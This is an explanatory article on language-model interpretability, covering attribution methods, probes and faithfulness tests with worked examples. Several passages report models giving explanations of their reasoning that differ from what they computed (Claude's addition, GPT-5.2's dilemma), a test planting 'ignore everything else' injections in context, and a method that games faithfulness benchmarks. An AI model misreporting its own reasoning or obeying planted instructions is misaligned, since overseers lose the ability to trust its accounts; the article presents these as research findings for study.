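# Feature importance, representation analysis and structural probes: what each reveals about a language model

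## What do researchers want to learn about how a language model works?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large models of this kind. Their developers design the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, but nobody decides what any one of those numbers is for. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the trained network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Among their methods, feature importance deals with the words that go into the model, while representation analysis and structural probes deal with the vectors of numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer.

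### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a text that calls for "Berlin". The model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still.

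*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes how a language model turns text into probabilities. The model first turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which revises them. Finally, the model converts the last token's vector into one score per vocabulary entry and uses a standard formula, the softmax, to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

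Inside a layer two things happen, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector for every token it may draw on. The better the match, the more of that token's content the model adds to the first token's vector. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Every layer adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the original plus the contributions of all the layers so far. Researchers call a token's vector at a given layer a representation, activation or hidden state. In a model that writes from left to right, a token's representation can draw only on that token and the ones before it, while in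 models that fill in blanks, such as Google's BERT, it can also draw on the ones after it.

A gradient lists, for each number in an input, how fast the output changes as that number changes slightly. It describes sensitivity only near that input, so it may not predict the effect of a large change well.

A linear map turns one vector into another by making each new number a weighted sum of the old ones. It can stretch, rotate or flatten a space but cannot bend it. Researchers choose this simple tool deliberately to get information out of a representation.

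### One sentence, four questions

An English verb agrees in number with its subject, so in the sentence "The cat that the dogs chased sleeps", the singular "cat" needs "sleeps" and not "sleep". The plural noun "dogs" makes this harder because it comes between the subject and the verb. Linguists call such a noun an attractor because it tends to pull the verb into agreement with itself. Both people and language models generally make more errors as the number of attractors grows, according to *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026). The clause "that the dogs chased" also separates the subject from the verb, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this distance as another source of confusion.

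A left-to-right model predicts the next verb here from the representation of "chased", the last word it has seen. But "chased" has the same form after a singular and a plural noun, and the nearest noun, "dogs", is not the verb's subject. For the model to choose the right verb form because of the subject, attention has to carry information about "cat" past "dogs" to the position of "chased".

Researchers test this by comparing the probabilities of the two verb forms. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) count a model as correct when it gives the right form the higher log-probability. If a form such as "admires" is two tokens, they add the log-probabilities of both. Saying that a model "prefers" a verb form means only that it gives that form the higher probability. Comparing the two forms also reduces the effect of word associations. A model may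 well have learned to associate cats with sleeping, but this should raise the probabilities of both "sleep" and "sleeps", so much of the effect cancels out and the difference mostly reflects grammatical number.

Suppose that the model prefers "sleeps". There are at least four things one might want to know about how that came about:

1. Which words made the model prefer "sleeps"?
2. Do its representations carry the information that the subject is singular?
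3. Do they place "cat" close to "sleeps", as the grammar of the sentence does?
4. If someone changes the information about number inside the model, does the verb change?

Feature importance, also called attribution, gives each part of the input a score for how much a given prediction depends on it. To find out whether representations carry the subject's number (singular or plural), researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a larger model's representations. They leave the larger model unchanged.

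The question about closeness refers to distance in a dependency tree, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In the example, one link joins "cat" to "sleeps", although four words separate them, while "dogs" is only two places before "sleeps" but three links away (by way of "chased" and "cat"). A structural probe is a linear map that researchers train so that squared distances between the mapped word representations match the number of links between the words. The probe requires the representation of "sleeps" as well, so researchers apply it after the model has processed the whole sentence. The last question on the list requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or a representation to see whether the output changes.

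Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A high importance score for "cat" does not show what information the model got from the word. A probe might detect whether the subject is singular or plural from a representation that does not affect the verb form the model produces.

### One word for several aims

Researchers use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" almost interchangeably for this work. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explicitly treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms and list "transparency" among the many terms that other papers use for related ideas. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call interpretability on its own "a broad, poorly defined concept".

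The best-known complaint is older. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word covers several distinct ideas, and that papers were claiming interpretability for their models without saying which of them they meant. He thought the demand for it arises when a score on test data fails to capture what people care about in real use, and he found five aims behind it:

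- **Trust.** People want grounds for relying on a model, which may mean more than knowing that it is usually right. It may matter which cases it gets wrong.
- **Causality.** Scientists hope that the associations a model has learned will suggest causes in the world, which they can then test by experiment.
- **Transferability.** Users want to know whether a model will hold up in new conditions. Lipton's example is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. In the data this was true, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively; a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have removed the very reason for their survival.
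- **Informativeness.** A doctor may want something from the model besides its verdict, for instance similar past cases.
- **Fair and ethical decisions.** People whom a model's output affects want to check the grounds for it and to contest them.

These aims call for different evidence. A linguist who studies "sleeps" and "sleep" mostly wants to know whether the model has learned a rule that works for new sentences, which is close to transferability. Someone whose loan application was rejected by a model wants to know what counted against that one application.

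Lipton also distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent in his strictest sense if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Weaker senses require only that each part make intuitive sense, or that the training algorithm be well understood. Post-hoc explanation extracts something useful from a finished model without necessarily showing how it works. No one can work through a model with billions of numbers by hand, so language models cannot be transparent in the strictest sense. Feature importance and probes are post-hoc, since both start from a finished model. Lipton did not dismiss post-hoc explanations, but he warned that tuning them to satisfy an audience may produce "misleading but plausible explanations".

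### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg turned that warning into a distinction the field still uses, between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes (Murdoch and colleagues call much the same thing "descriptive accuracy"). Plausibility is how well the explanation convinces a person.

In the agreement task, a plausible explanation of a model's choice can be false. Michaelov and Arnett tested small language models at many points during training. Early on, the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" almost regardless of the subject, apparently because "is" is the more common word. Anyone who saw such a model choose "is" after a singular noun would naturally explain the choice by the singular subject. That explanation fits the rules of grammar but is false of the model, which would have chosen "is" after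 a plural noun too.

Models also produce such explanations themselves. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path approximates the sum while a parallel path works out its exact last digit, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This answer is convincing because people explain addition that way, and the model learned from people's explanations. The tracing found a different procedure from the one the model described, although Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

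*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of its behavior helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, as a faithful explanation should. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved despite that principle. Across 18 models, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all the predictor models serving as observers. Overall, though, the explanations helped, closing 11 to 37 percent of the gap between the observers' accuracy without them and perfect prediction. This is evidence against dismissing models' explanations of themselves, though a test of this kind cannot show what happened inside the model.

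Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its output. The consequences can be serious, as in their example of a judge who mistakes a plausible explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning.

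*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached its answer even when the answer is wrong. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the model's true reasoning to compare an explanation with. Researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

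### Three strengths of claim

Much confusion about these methods comes from mistaking a weaker result for a stronger one. Suppose X is some piece of information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. A researcher may claim that the model's output varies with X, that X can be decoded from the model's representation, or that the model uses X.

**The output varies with X.** Researchers show this by changing the input and observing the output. For example, they replace "cat" with "cats" and check whether the model's preference moves from "sleeps" to "sleep". Michaelov and Arnett's experiments are of this type, and they show why researchers should vary the other words too. Their models first favored the more common verb form, then went through a phase in which the noun next to the verb had a strong effect: accuracy rose when that noun matched the subject and fell in some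 cases when it did not. A test without mismatched nouns, called attractors, would have shown only improvement. Importance scores also belong at this level, because they relate the input to the output without showing what the model computes in between.

**X is decodable from the representation.** A probe that predicts the subject's number from the vector at "chased" shows that the information is recoverable there, but not that anything later in the model depends on it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Similarly, Barez and colleagues note that a representation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They add that a probe may be detecting something that only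 tends to accompany the property, and that a probe's failure does not prove the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to find it.

**The model uses X.** Testing this claim requires changing X inside the model. Millière and Buckner use a definition of cause from the philosophy of science, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) comes close to such a test for grammatical number. In each of six language models, Schiffman found a single direction in the late layers that tracks whether the verb should be singular or plural. For the opening "The key next to the cabinets", one of the models gave "is" a probability of 0.51 and "are" 0.06. When he flipped the representation along that direction and left the input alone, "is" fell to 0.01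 and "are" rose to 0.75. No probe result could have established that changing the representation changes the verb.

Even an intervention can mislead when it has little effect. In Schiffman's second task, a model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Flipping a small set of directions at the last word made the model predict the other name. Deleting the same directions left the behaviour largely unchanged, probably because the model carries the information in more than one place. If he had tried only the deletion, he might have concluded that the model did not use those directions.

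## Which input words does a prediction depend on?

A feature-importance method needs the prediction as a single number, f, to score the input words. For "The cat that the dogs chased", a sensible f is the log-probability of "sleeps" minus that of "sleep", so the scores mostly reflect grammatical number. Yin and Neubig found such contrastive scores easier to interpret than scores for the chosen token alone, as Nguyen notes in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026).

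The methods differ mainly in how they treat words that change each other's effect, and two words are enough to see this. Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores:

| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not good" | −2 |

On its own, "good" raises the score by 2. After "not", it lowers the score by 1, from −1 to −2. No single number is obviously right for "good" in "not good", and the methods assign different ones.

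### Removing one word

Leave-one-out deletes a word, runs the model again and records the change:

score of a word = f(full input) − f(input without that word)

For "not" this gives −2 − 2 = −4, and for "good" it gives −2 − (−1) = −1. Each number is the correct effect of that deletion, but they add up to −5, while the whole phrase moved the score from 0 to −2. The two words have a joint effect of −3 on top of their separate effects of −1 and +2, and leave-one-out counts the joint effect twice, once for each word.

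Scores that avoid this satisfy a property called completeness, which means they add up to the output on the actual input minus the output on a baseline input. The baseline is the "empty" input against which the method measures change. Here the scores should add up to −2 − 0 = −2.

Leave-one-out can also miss an effect altogether. If two sentences in a prompt both state the answer, deleting either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so both score zero.

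Another difficulty is that deleting a word can leave ungrammatical text, such as "The that the dogs chased", and this alone may make a language model less certain about the verb. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raise the same worry about altered images, where the output may drop only because the training data contained nothing like them. Replacing "cat" with "cats" keeps the sentence grammatical, but this measures the effect of making the subject plural rather than removing it.

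### Following the slope

Leave-one-out needs a run of the model for every word. A gradient gives the model's sensitivity to all the words in a single backward pass, but it requires inputs that can vary smoothly. Let x1 be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let x2 do the same for "good". This function then reproduces all four sentiment scores:

f = −x1 + 2·x2 − 3·x1·x2

Gradient times input multiplies each input by the slope of f in that input's direction. When both words are present, the slope is −1 − 3·x2 = −4 for "not" and 2 − 3·x1 = −1 for "good". The resulting scores equal the leave-one-out scores because f is a straight line in each word when the other is held fixed, so the slope gives the exact effect of setting that word to zero.

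Real networks are nonlinear, so gradient times input can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A sentiment model that is already certain can behave the same way, so that a small change to any one word doesn't affect its output.

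Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the slope all the way from the baseline to the actual input. With b for the baseline and α running from 0 to 1:

score of input i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i at the point b + α(x − b) dα

In practice, a program moves from the baseline to the input in small equal steps, computes the gradient at each one, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in that input. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient computations. In the example, the path starts with no words and adds both at the same rate, so x1 = x2 = α. The slope for "not" is −1 − 3α, which averages −2.5. The slope for "good" is 2 − 3α, which starts at +2, ends at −1 and averages +0.5. The scores add up to −2, as completeness requires, because the small changes along a path add up to the total change between its ends.

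The scores depend on the baseline as much as on the path. If the path starts from "good" instead of from nothing, only x1 changes along it. "Not" then gets −4 and "good" gets 0, and the scores add up to a different total, the fall from +2 to −2. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point with the function x1·x2 in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and conclude that each answer is valid for its own comparison.

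For a language model, x is a list of vectors, one per token, so a token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its vector. A common baseline is a vector of zeros. Most points between zero and the vector for "cat" do not correspond to any word, so integrated gradients measures slopes at inputs the model never receives in use. Nguyen cites two variants that, for this reason, take other paths and get different scores.

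Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients by listing properties that any good method should have and arguing that theirs was the natural method to satisfy them. One of these properties, implementation invariance, requires that two networks get identical scores if they give the same output for every input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument with four other sets of properties, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results show that the method is principled, but they are a reason to prefer it only for someone who cares about those properties.

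Nguyen found that completeness can also fail in practice for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks. The router may switch blocks along the path from the baseline, which makes the output jump by an amount that the gradients do not capture. On the model OLMoE-1B-7B, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the real change in output was still 47 percent of that change after 200 steps. When Nguyen kept the router's choices fixed, the gap shrank to 17 percent.

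The choice of f also mattered. Nguyen ran integrated gradients on both a token's probability and its log-probability. Log-probability rises whenever probability does, but the two rankings of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of only 0.47.

### Adding words in every order

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a group's earnings among its members. Applied to text, the idea is to start with no words, add them one at a time, and credit each word with the change it causes on arrival. Since the change depends on which words are already there, the method averages over all possible orders:

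| Order | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first, then "good" | −1 | −1 |
| "good" first, then "not" | −4 | +2 |
| Average | −2.5 | +0.5 |

With more words it is quicker to group the orders by which words come before the one in question. For an input of d words, with S standing for any set of the other words:

score of word i = Σ over all S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

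The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized Shapley values under the name SHAP. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more regardless of which other features are present, that feature's score must not fall.

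In the example, Shapley values coincide with integrated gradients because f contains only products of different inputs. The two methods can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), going from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 determines the minimum all along the path. Shapley values give each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one method over the other "somewhat subjective".

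Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the words, which takes over a million runs for 20 words. Programs therefore sample orders at random or use the regression shortcut described below.

A harder problem is how to define f when some words are absent, since most models cannot take an input with missing words. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output over inputs that share the remaining words. Computing this average requires knowing which words tend to occur together, so in practice they often assume that features are independent and replace the missing words with values from other inputs.

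The two versions can give very different scores. Suppose a model's output depends on the word "Francisco" but not on "San". If the average uses realistic word combinations, "San" alone raises the expected output, because "Francisco" so often follows it, and "San" gets credit for a prediction in which the model never used it. If the gaps are filled independently, "San" gets no credit, but the model has to process odd pairs such as "San yesterday". Sarpong and Commey describe researchers on both sides. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum object that the realistic average confuses association with cause, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that independent filling tests the model on inputs that never occur. The first objection seems stronger when the question is which words a model's output depends on, since a word the model doesn't use should score zero.

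### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a prediction with a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input. For text it works as follows:

1. Make many variants of the input by deleting random words.
2. Run the complex model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
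4. Fit a linear model, g = w0 + w1·z1 + w2·z2 + …, where z is 1 for each word that is present, so that the weighted squared errors are as small as possible. A penalty keeps the number of nonzero terms low.

The fitted numbers w1, w2 and so on are the scores. No straight-line formula fits all four sentiment values exactly, so the scores depend on how much weight each variant gets in the fit. If all four variants count equally, "not" gets −2.5 and "good" gets +0.5. If the weight halves with every missing word, the scores become −3 and exactly 0. As the weight of the empty input approaches zero, they approach −4 and −1, the leave-one-out scores. Changing only this weighting, which sets how "local" the explanation is, can therefore turn "good" from a positive word into a negative one.

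Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb and generally do not produce Shapley values. They worked out the weights that do. For a variant that keeps k of d words, the weight is

(d − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose k words from d) × k × (d − k) ]

With four words, a variant that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 0.25, and one that keeps two gets 0.125. The formula gives the empty and full inputs infinite weight, so the linear model must match both exactly, which guarantees completeness. This method, called Kernel SHAP, can approximate Shapley values from a sample of the variants, with a fraction of the computation needed for exact values.

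SHAP and LIME need only a model's outputs, and both have convenient software. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) analyzed some 2,000 papers on language model interpretability and found that researchers outside the field of language processing favor these two methods, probably because they are easy to apply.

### Passing the score backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation uses the inside of the network. It begins with the output score and hands it back layer by layer until it reaches the words. Each unit divides what it receives among its inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed:

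R_i = Σ over units j of ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) × R_j

Here R_j is the score unit j passes on, and z_ij is the value of input i times the weight connecting it to j. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the word scores add up to the output. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominator because the division becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel.

A small network can compute the sentiment scores as f = −x1 + 2·x2 − 3h, where the hidden unit h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) equals 1 only when both words are present. With both present, the output of −2 is the sum of −1 from "not", +2 from "good" and −3 from h. Both words contribute equally to h, so splitting its −3 between them gives final scores of −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". But h also contains a constant, −1. If the constant takes a share as well, each word receives −3 from h and the constant receives +3.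 The final scores are then −4 and −1, so the choice of how to divide h's contribution has again changed the sign of "good".

Sundararajan and colleagues criticize relevance propagation because its scores depend on a network's internal details, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. This is a fault if the goal is to learn how the output responds to the input, but it may not be if the goal is to study a particular network. Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass, which makes it attractive for long prompts. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP, a version for transformers (the architecture of most language models), to score the tokens in prompts used to get a model to design optimization algorithms.

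### Where the methods part ways

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum | What the score measures | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −4 | −1 | −5 | Effect of deleting the word from the full phrase | One run per word |
| Gradient times input | −4 | −1 | −5 | Slope at the full phrase | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients from no words | −2.5 | +0.5 | −2 | Average slope from nothing to the full phrase | 20 to 300 gradients |
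| Integrated gradients from "good" | −4 | 0 | −4 | Average slope from "good" to "not good" | 20 to 300 gradients |
| Shapley values | −2.5 | +0.5 | −2 | Average effect of adding the word, over all orders | 2^d runs if exact |
| LIME, weight halved per missing word | −3 | 0 | −3 | Slope of a weighted linear fit | One run per variant |
| Relevance propagation, no share for constants | −2.5 | +0.5 | −2 | Share of the output handed back through the network | One backward pass |

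Every row is correct and uses the same four sentiment values. Deleting "good" from "not good" would raise the score from −2 to −1, so "good" is negative when measured by deletion. It is slightly positive when measured by its average contribution with and without "not" beside it.

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices. A method may have to specify what the absence of a word means, which baseline to compare with, which path to take from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs to try and how to weight them, and how to divide a score as it passes backward through the network. Leave-one-out and Shapley values can use the same removal rule and baseline, but they differ in weighting because leave-one-out only measures the effect of removing a word from an otherwise complete input. Kernel SHAP and LIME also differ in weighting. The two rows for integrated gradients differ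 only in the baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods make different choices, researchers can't learn anything about the model from their disagreement, and they ask researchers to report the choices along with the scores.

The toy example makes some methods look more alike than they are on real models. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) had language models write short biographies from lists of facts, then scored the facts with several methods. The fact LIME scored highest was in the top two score levels of leave-one-out in 76 percent of cases. The same was true of gradient times input in only 25 percent of cases, although it matches leave-one-out exactly on "not good". LIME and leave-one-out both measure how the output changes when sentences are removed. Gradient times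 input uses the slope at the full input, which is a poor guide to the effect of removing a sentence when the function curves.

### When the model writes the text itself

A sentiment model gives one output for one input, but a chatbot produces hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". "Le chien est" does much to help the model predict "noir" because it makes an adjective likely, but an explanation of where the meaning of "noir" comes from should identify "black".

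Nguyen measured how much this matters by applying integrated gradients to OLMoE's short answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the total importance, the question 25 percent, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) 10 percent. The other 36 percent went to the formatting tokens around the messages, largely to the marker at the start of the text. When Nguyen scored only the prompt, about half of its five highest-ranked tokens were new.

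A high score for the model's own words does not show that the prompt didn't matter. Nguyen describes someone investigating an invented fact in a summary. The words just before the fact get high scores, but the scores only show what helped to predict the next token, so they don't rule out the source document as a cause. To find out whether a passage of the document led to the error, one has to hold the summary up to that point fixed and score only the document's passages.

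*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces the task of context attribution, which is finding the parts of the supplied text that led a model to make a given statement. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary citation, which looks for passages that support the statement. When a model misreads a passage and states something false, no passage supports the statement, but context attribution should still identify the misread passage.

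ContextCite adapts LIME's approach to long documents. It divides the context into sentences, removes a random selection of them and has the model compute how probable its original response would have been without them. After a few dozen runs, ContextCite fits a linear model that predicts this probability, on a logarithmic scale, from the sentences that were present. Each sentence's fitted weight is its score. Unlike LIME, ContextCite does not favor variants close to the original, since every subset of sentences is equally likely to be drawn. With the two words of "not good" as sources and no further adjustments, the scores would be −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good".

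Fitting a linear model to 98 sentences would normally take at least 98 runs, as would leave-one-out. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 in one example. Fewer runs can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, so they use a fitting method (LASSO) that sets most of the weights to zero. They tested this method, ContextCite, on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, similarity of meaning and attention weights at finding sentences whose removal made the response less probable. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

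Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted hidden instructions in the context, such as an order to ignore everything else, to test whether the scores could be used to find them. When such an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time. This is a favorable case, since a successful attack by definition has a large effect on the response.

ContextCite requires the probability of a fixed response, but many commercial models return only text. For these models, Rezaee and colleagues train a separate network to recognize which of a model's prompts and responses belong together, then use it to identify the influential sentences. The resulting scores are accurate only to the extent that this network matches the original model's behavior.

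### Influence that passes through earlier steps

To explain one statement in a response, ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the response fixed. It can therefore miss a prompt sentence that influenced the statement only through that earlier text. Suppose a model solves a word problem in steps, using a number from the prompt in step one and only the result of step one in the answer. Removing the number from the prompt may hardly affect the answer, because step one is still in place.

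*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents a framework called CAGE, which can use any ordinary importance method. At each step of the response, CAGE applies the method to score all the earlier text, both the prompt and the model's own sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each step add up to 1. These scores become the weights in a graph whose arrows run from earlier text to later text. To calculate a prompt sentence's influence on the answer, CAGE multiplies the weights along each route between them and then adds up the results for all routes.

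Say that step one depends 0.8 on prompt sentence A and 0.2 on sentence B, and that the answer depends 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.6 on step one. Looking only at direct influence, B matters three times as much as A. With the route through step one included, A gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and B gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, and the order is reversed. For the whole text at once, with A now standing for the table of direct weights and I for the identity matrix, the total influence is

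A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A² covers routes with one stop on the way, A³ those with two, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers of a network) and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. Using five underlying importance methods, they compared it with the usual practice of adding up direct influences. The tasks were listing facts from a prompt, arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and MorehopQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning.

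Coverage, measured on the word problems, is the share of relevant prompt sentences that received roughly an equal portion of the importance. CAGE raised it in 17 of 20 comparisons and by 40 percent on average. The gains were largest for methods that started low. With simple sentence removal on the smaller Llama model, for example, coverage rose from 0.24 to 0.42. With integrated gradients on the larger one, it fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15. Coverage counts the sentences a person would need to solve the problem and assumes that they matter equally, so it is an imperfect measure of what the model did.

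Deletion tests avoid that assumption. Walker and Ewetz blanked out prompt sentences in order of importance and recorded how quickly the original output became improbable. CAGE's order did better in every comparison reported in the main paper, by an average of 11 percent on the facts and MorehopQA tasks and 16 percent on arithmetic. They did not compare CAGE with ContextCite or other methods that fit a simple model, so it improves on adding up direct scores but not necessarily on other methods. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the idea to models that read images as well as text, using a table of each token's direct contributions to every later token.

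CAGE sets negative scores to zero. Walker and Ewetz found that results got considerably worse when they kept negative values, which can cancel or grow out of control as they pass along the graph. But applied to the Shapley scores for "not good", this rule would change −2.5 to zero and scale +0.5 up to 1, so "good" would get all the credit and "not", the word that turns the phrase negative, would get none.

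## Do importance scores describe the model correctly?

In the phrase "not good", the methods of the previous section gave "good" scores between −1 and +0.5, and all of these were correct calculations. Whether such a score describes the model correctly depends on what it is supposed to describe, and papers often leave that open. In a 2021 review of 70 papers on interpretability, Hase and Shen complained that researchers rarely distinguish between three possible objects of an importance score:

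- one trained model, with its weights fixed
- the range of models that a training procedure produces, given random variation between runs
- the task itself, meaning which parts of the input anyone would need to solve it

A word can be essential to a task even if a particular model doesn't use it. For example, "cat" determines whether "The cat that the dogs chased" should continue with "sleeps" or "sleep". A model may not use "cat" at all and always produce the more common verb form, in which case a score of zero for "cat" is correct. Another model, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, may depend on "cat" heavily. Hase and Shen thought that confusing importance to the task with importance to the model was one reason results in the field did not build on one another, since papers that seemed to compare methods often addressed different questions.

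A single ranking of words by importance cannot always be right about every model that training might produce. Suppose two words nearly always occur together, and training sometimes produces a model that relies on the first and sometimes one that relies on the second. An accurate ranking then has to change from model to model, and a single ranking for all the models will be wrong about some of them unless it leaves the two words unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this argument as a theorem and gives a computer-checked proof. Most of the tests below concern one trained model.

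### Removing the words that matter

Most automatic tests of faithfulness remove the supposedly important words and observe the model's output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two such measures. Let m be the probability the model gives to its original answer, x the full input, and r the words an explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

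sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9. This falls to 0.3 without the words the explanation picks out, and to 0.8 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model needed the words, and low sufficiency (despite the name), because the words were nearly enough by themselves. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a text states the answer twice and the explanation picks out one statement, sufficiency may be close to 0, but so may comprehensiveness, because the model can still use the other statement.

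For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words in turn and averaged the results. They tested gradients, LIME and attention weights against random scores. On movie reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, gradients 0.14, attention weights 0.13 and random scores 0.06. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, LIME had 0.21 and attention weights 0.04, barely more than the 0.03 for random scores.

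DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well the scores matched words that people had highlighted. On the movie reviews, the three methods ranked in the opposite order, with attention weights first and LIME last. Hase and Shen warn that researchers who treat human highlights as the correct answer are measuring plausibility and may reward deceptive explanations.

The 2019 movie-review model combined BERT with an older type of network. Researchers still use this kind of test on much larger models, for example to evaluate ContextCite and CAGE.

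### Inputs the model never met

A comprehensiveness of 0.6 may occur because the model lost evidence it was using, or because it reacted to text unlike anything in its training data, such as "The that the dogs chased". The score does not show which. Sufficiency tests have this problem at least as much, since they give the model a few isolated words.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this weakness. Its method detects when words are missing from an input and changes the model's output only in those cases. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of random importance scores from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2 on ordinary inputs.

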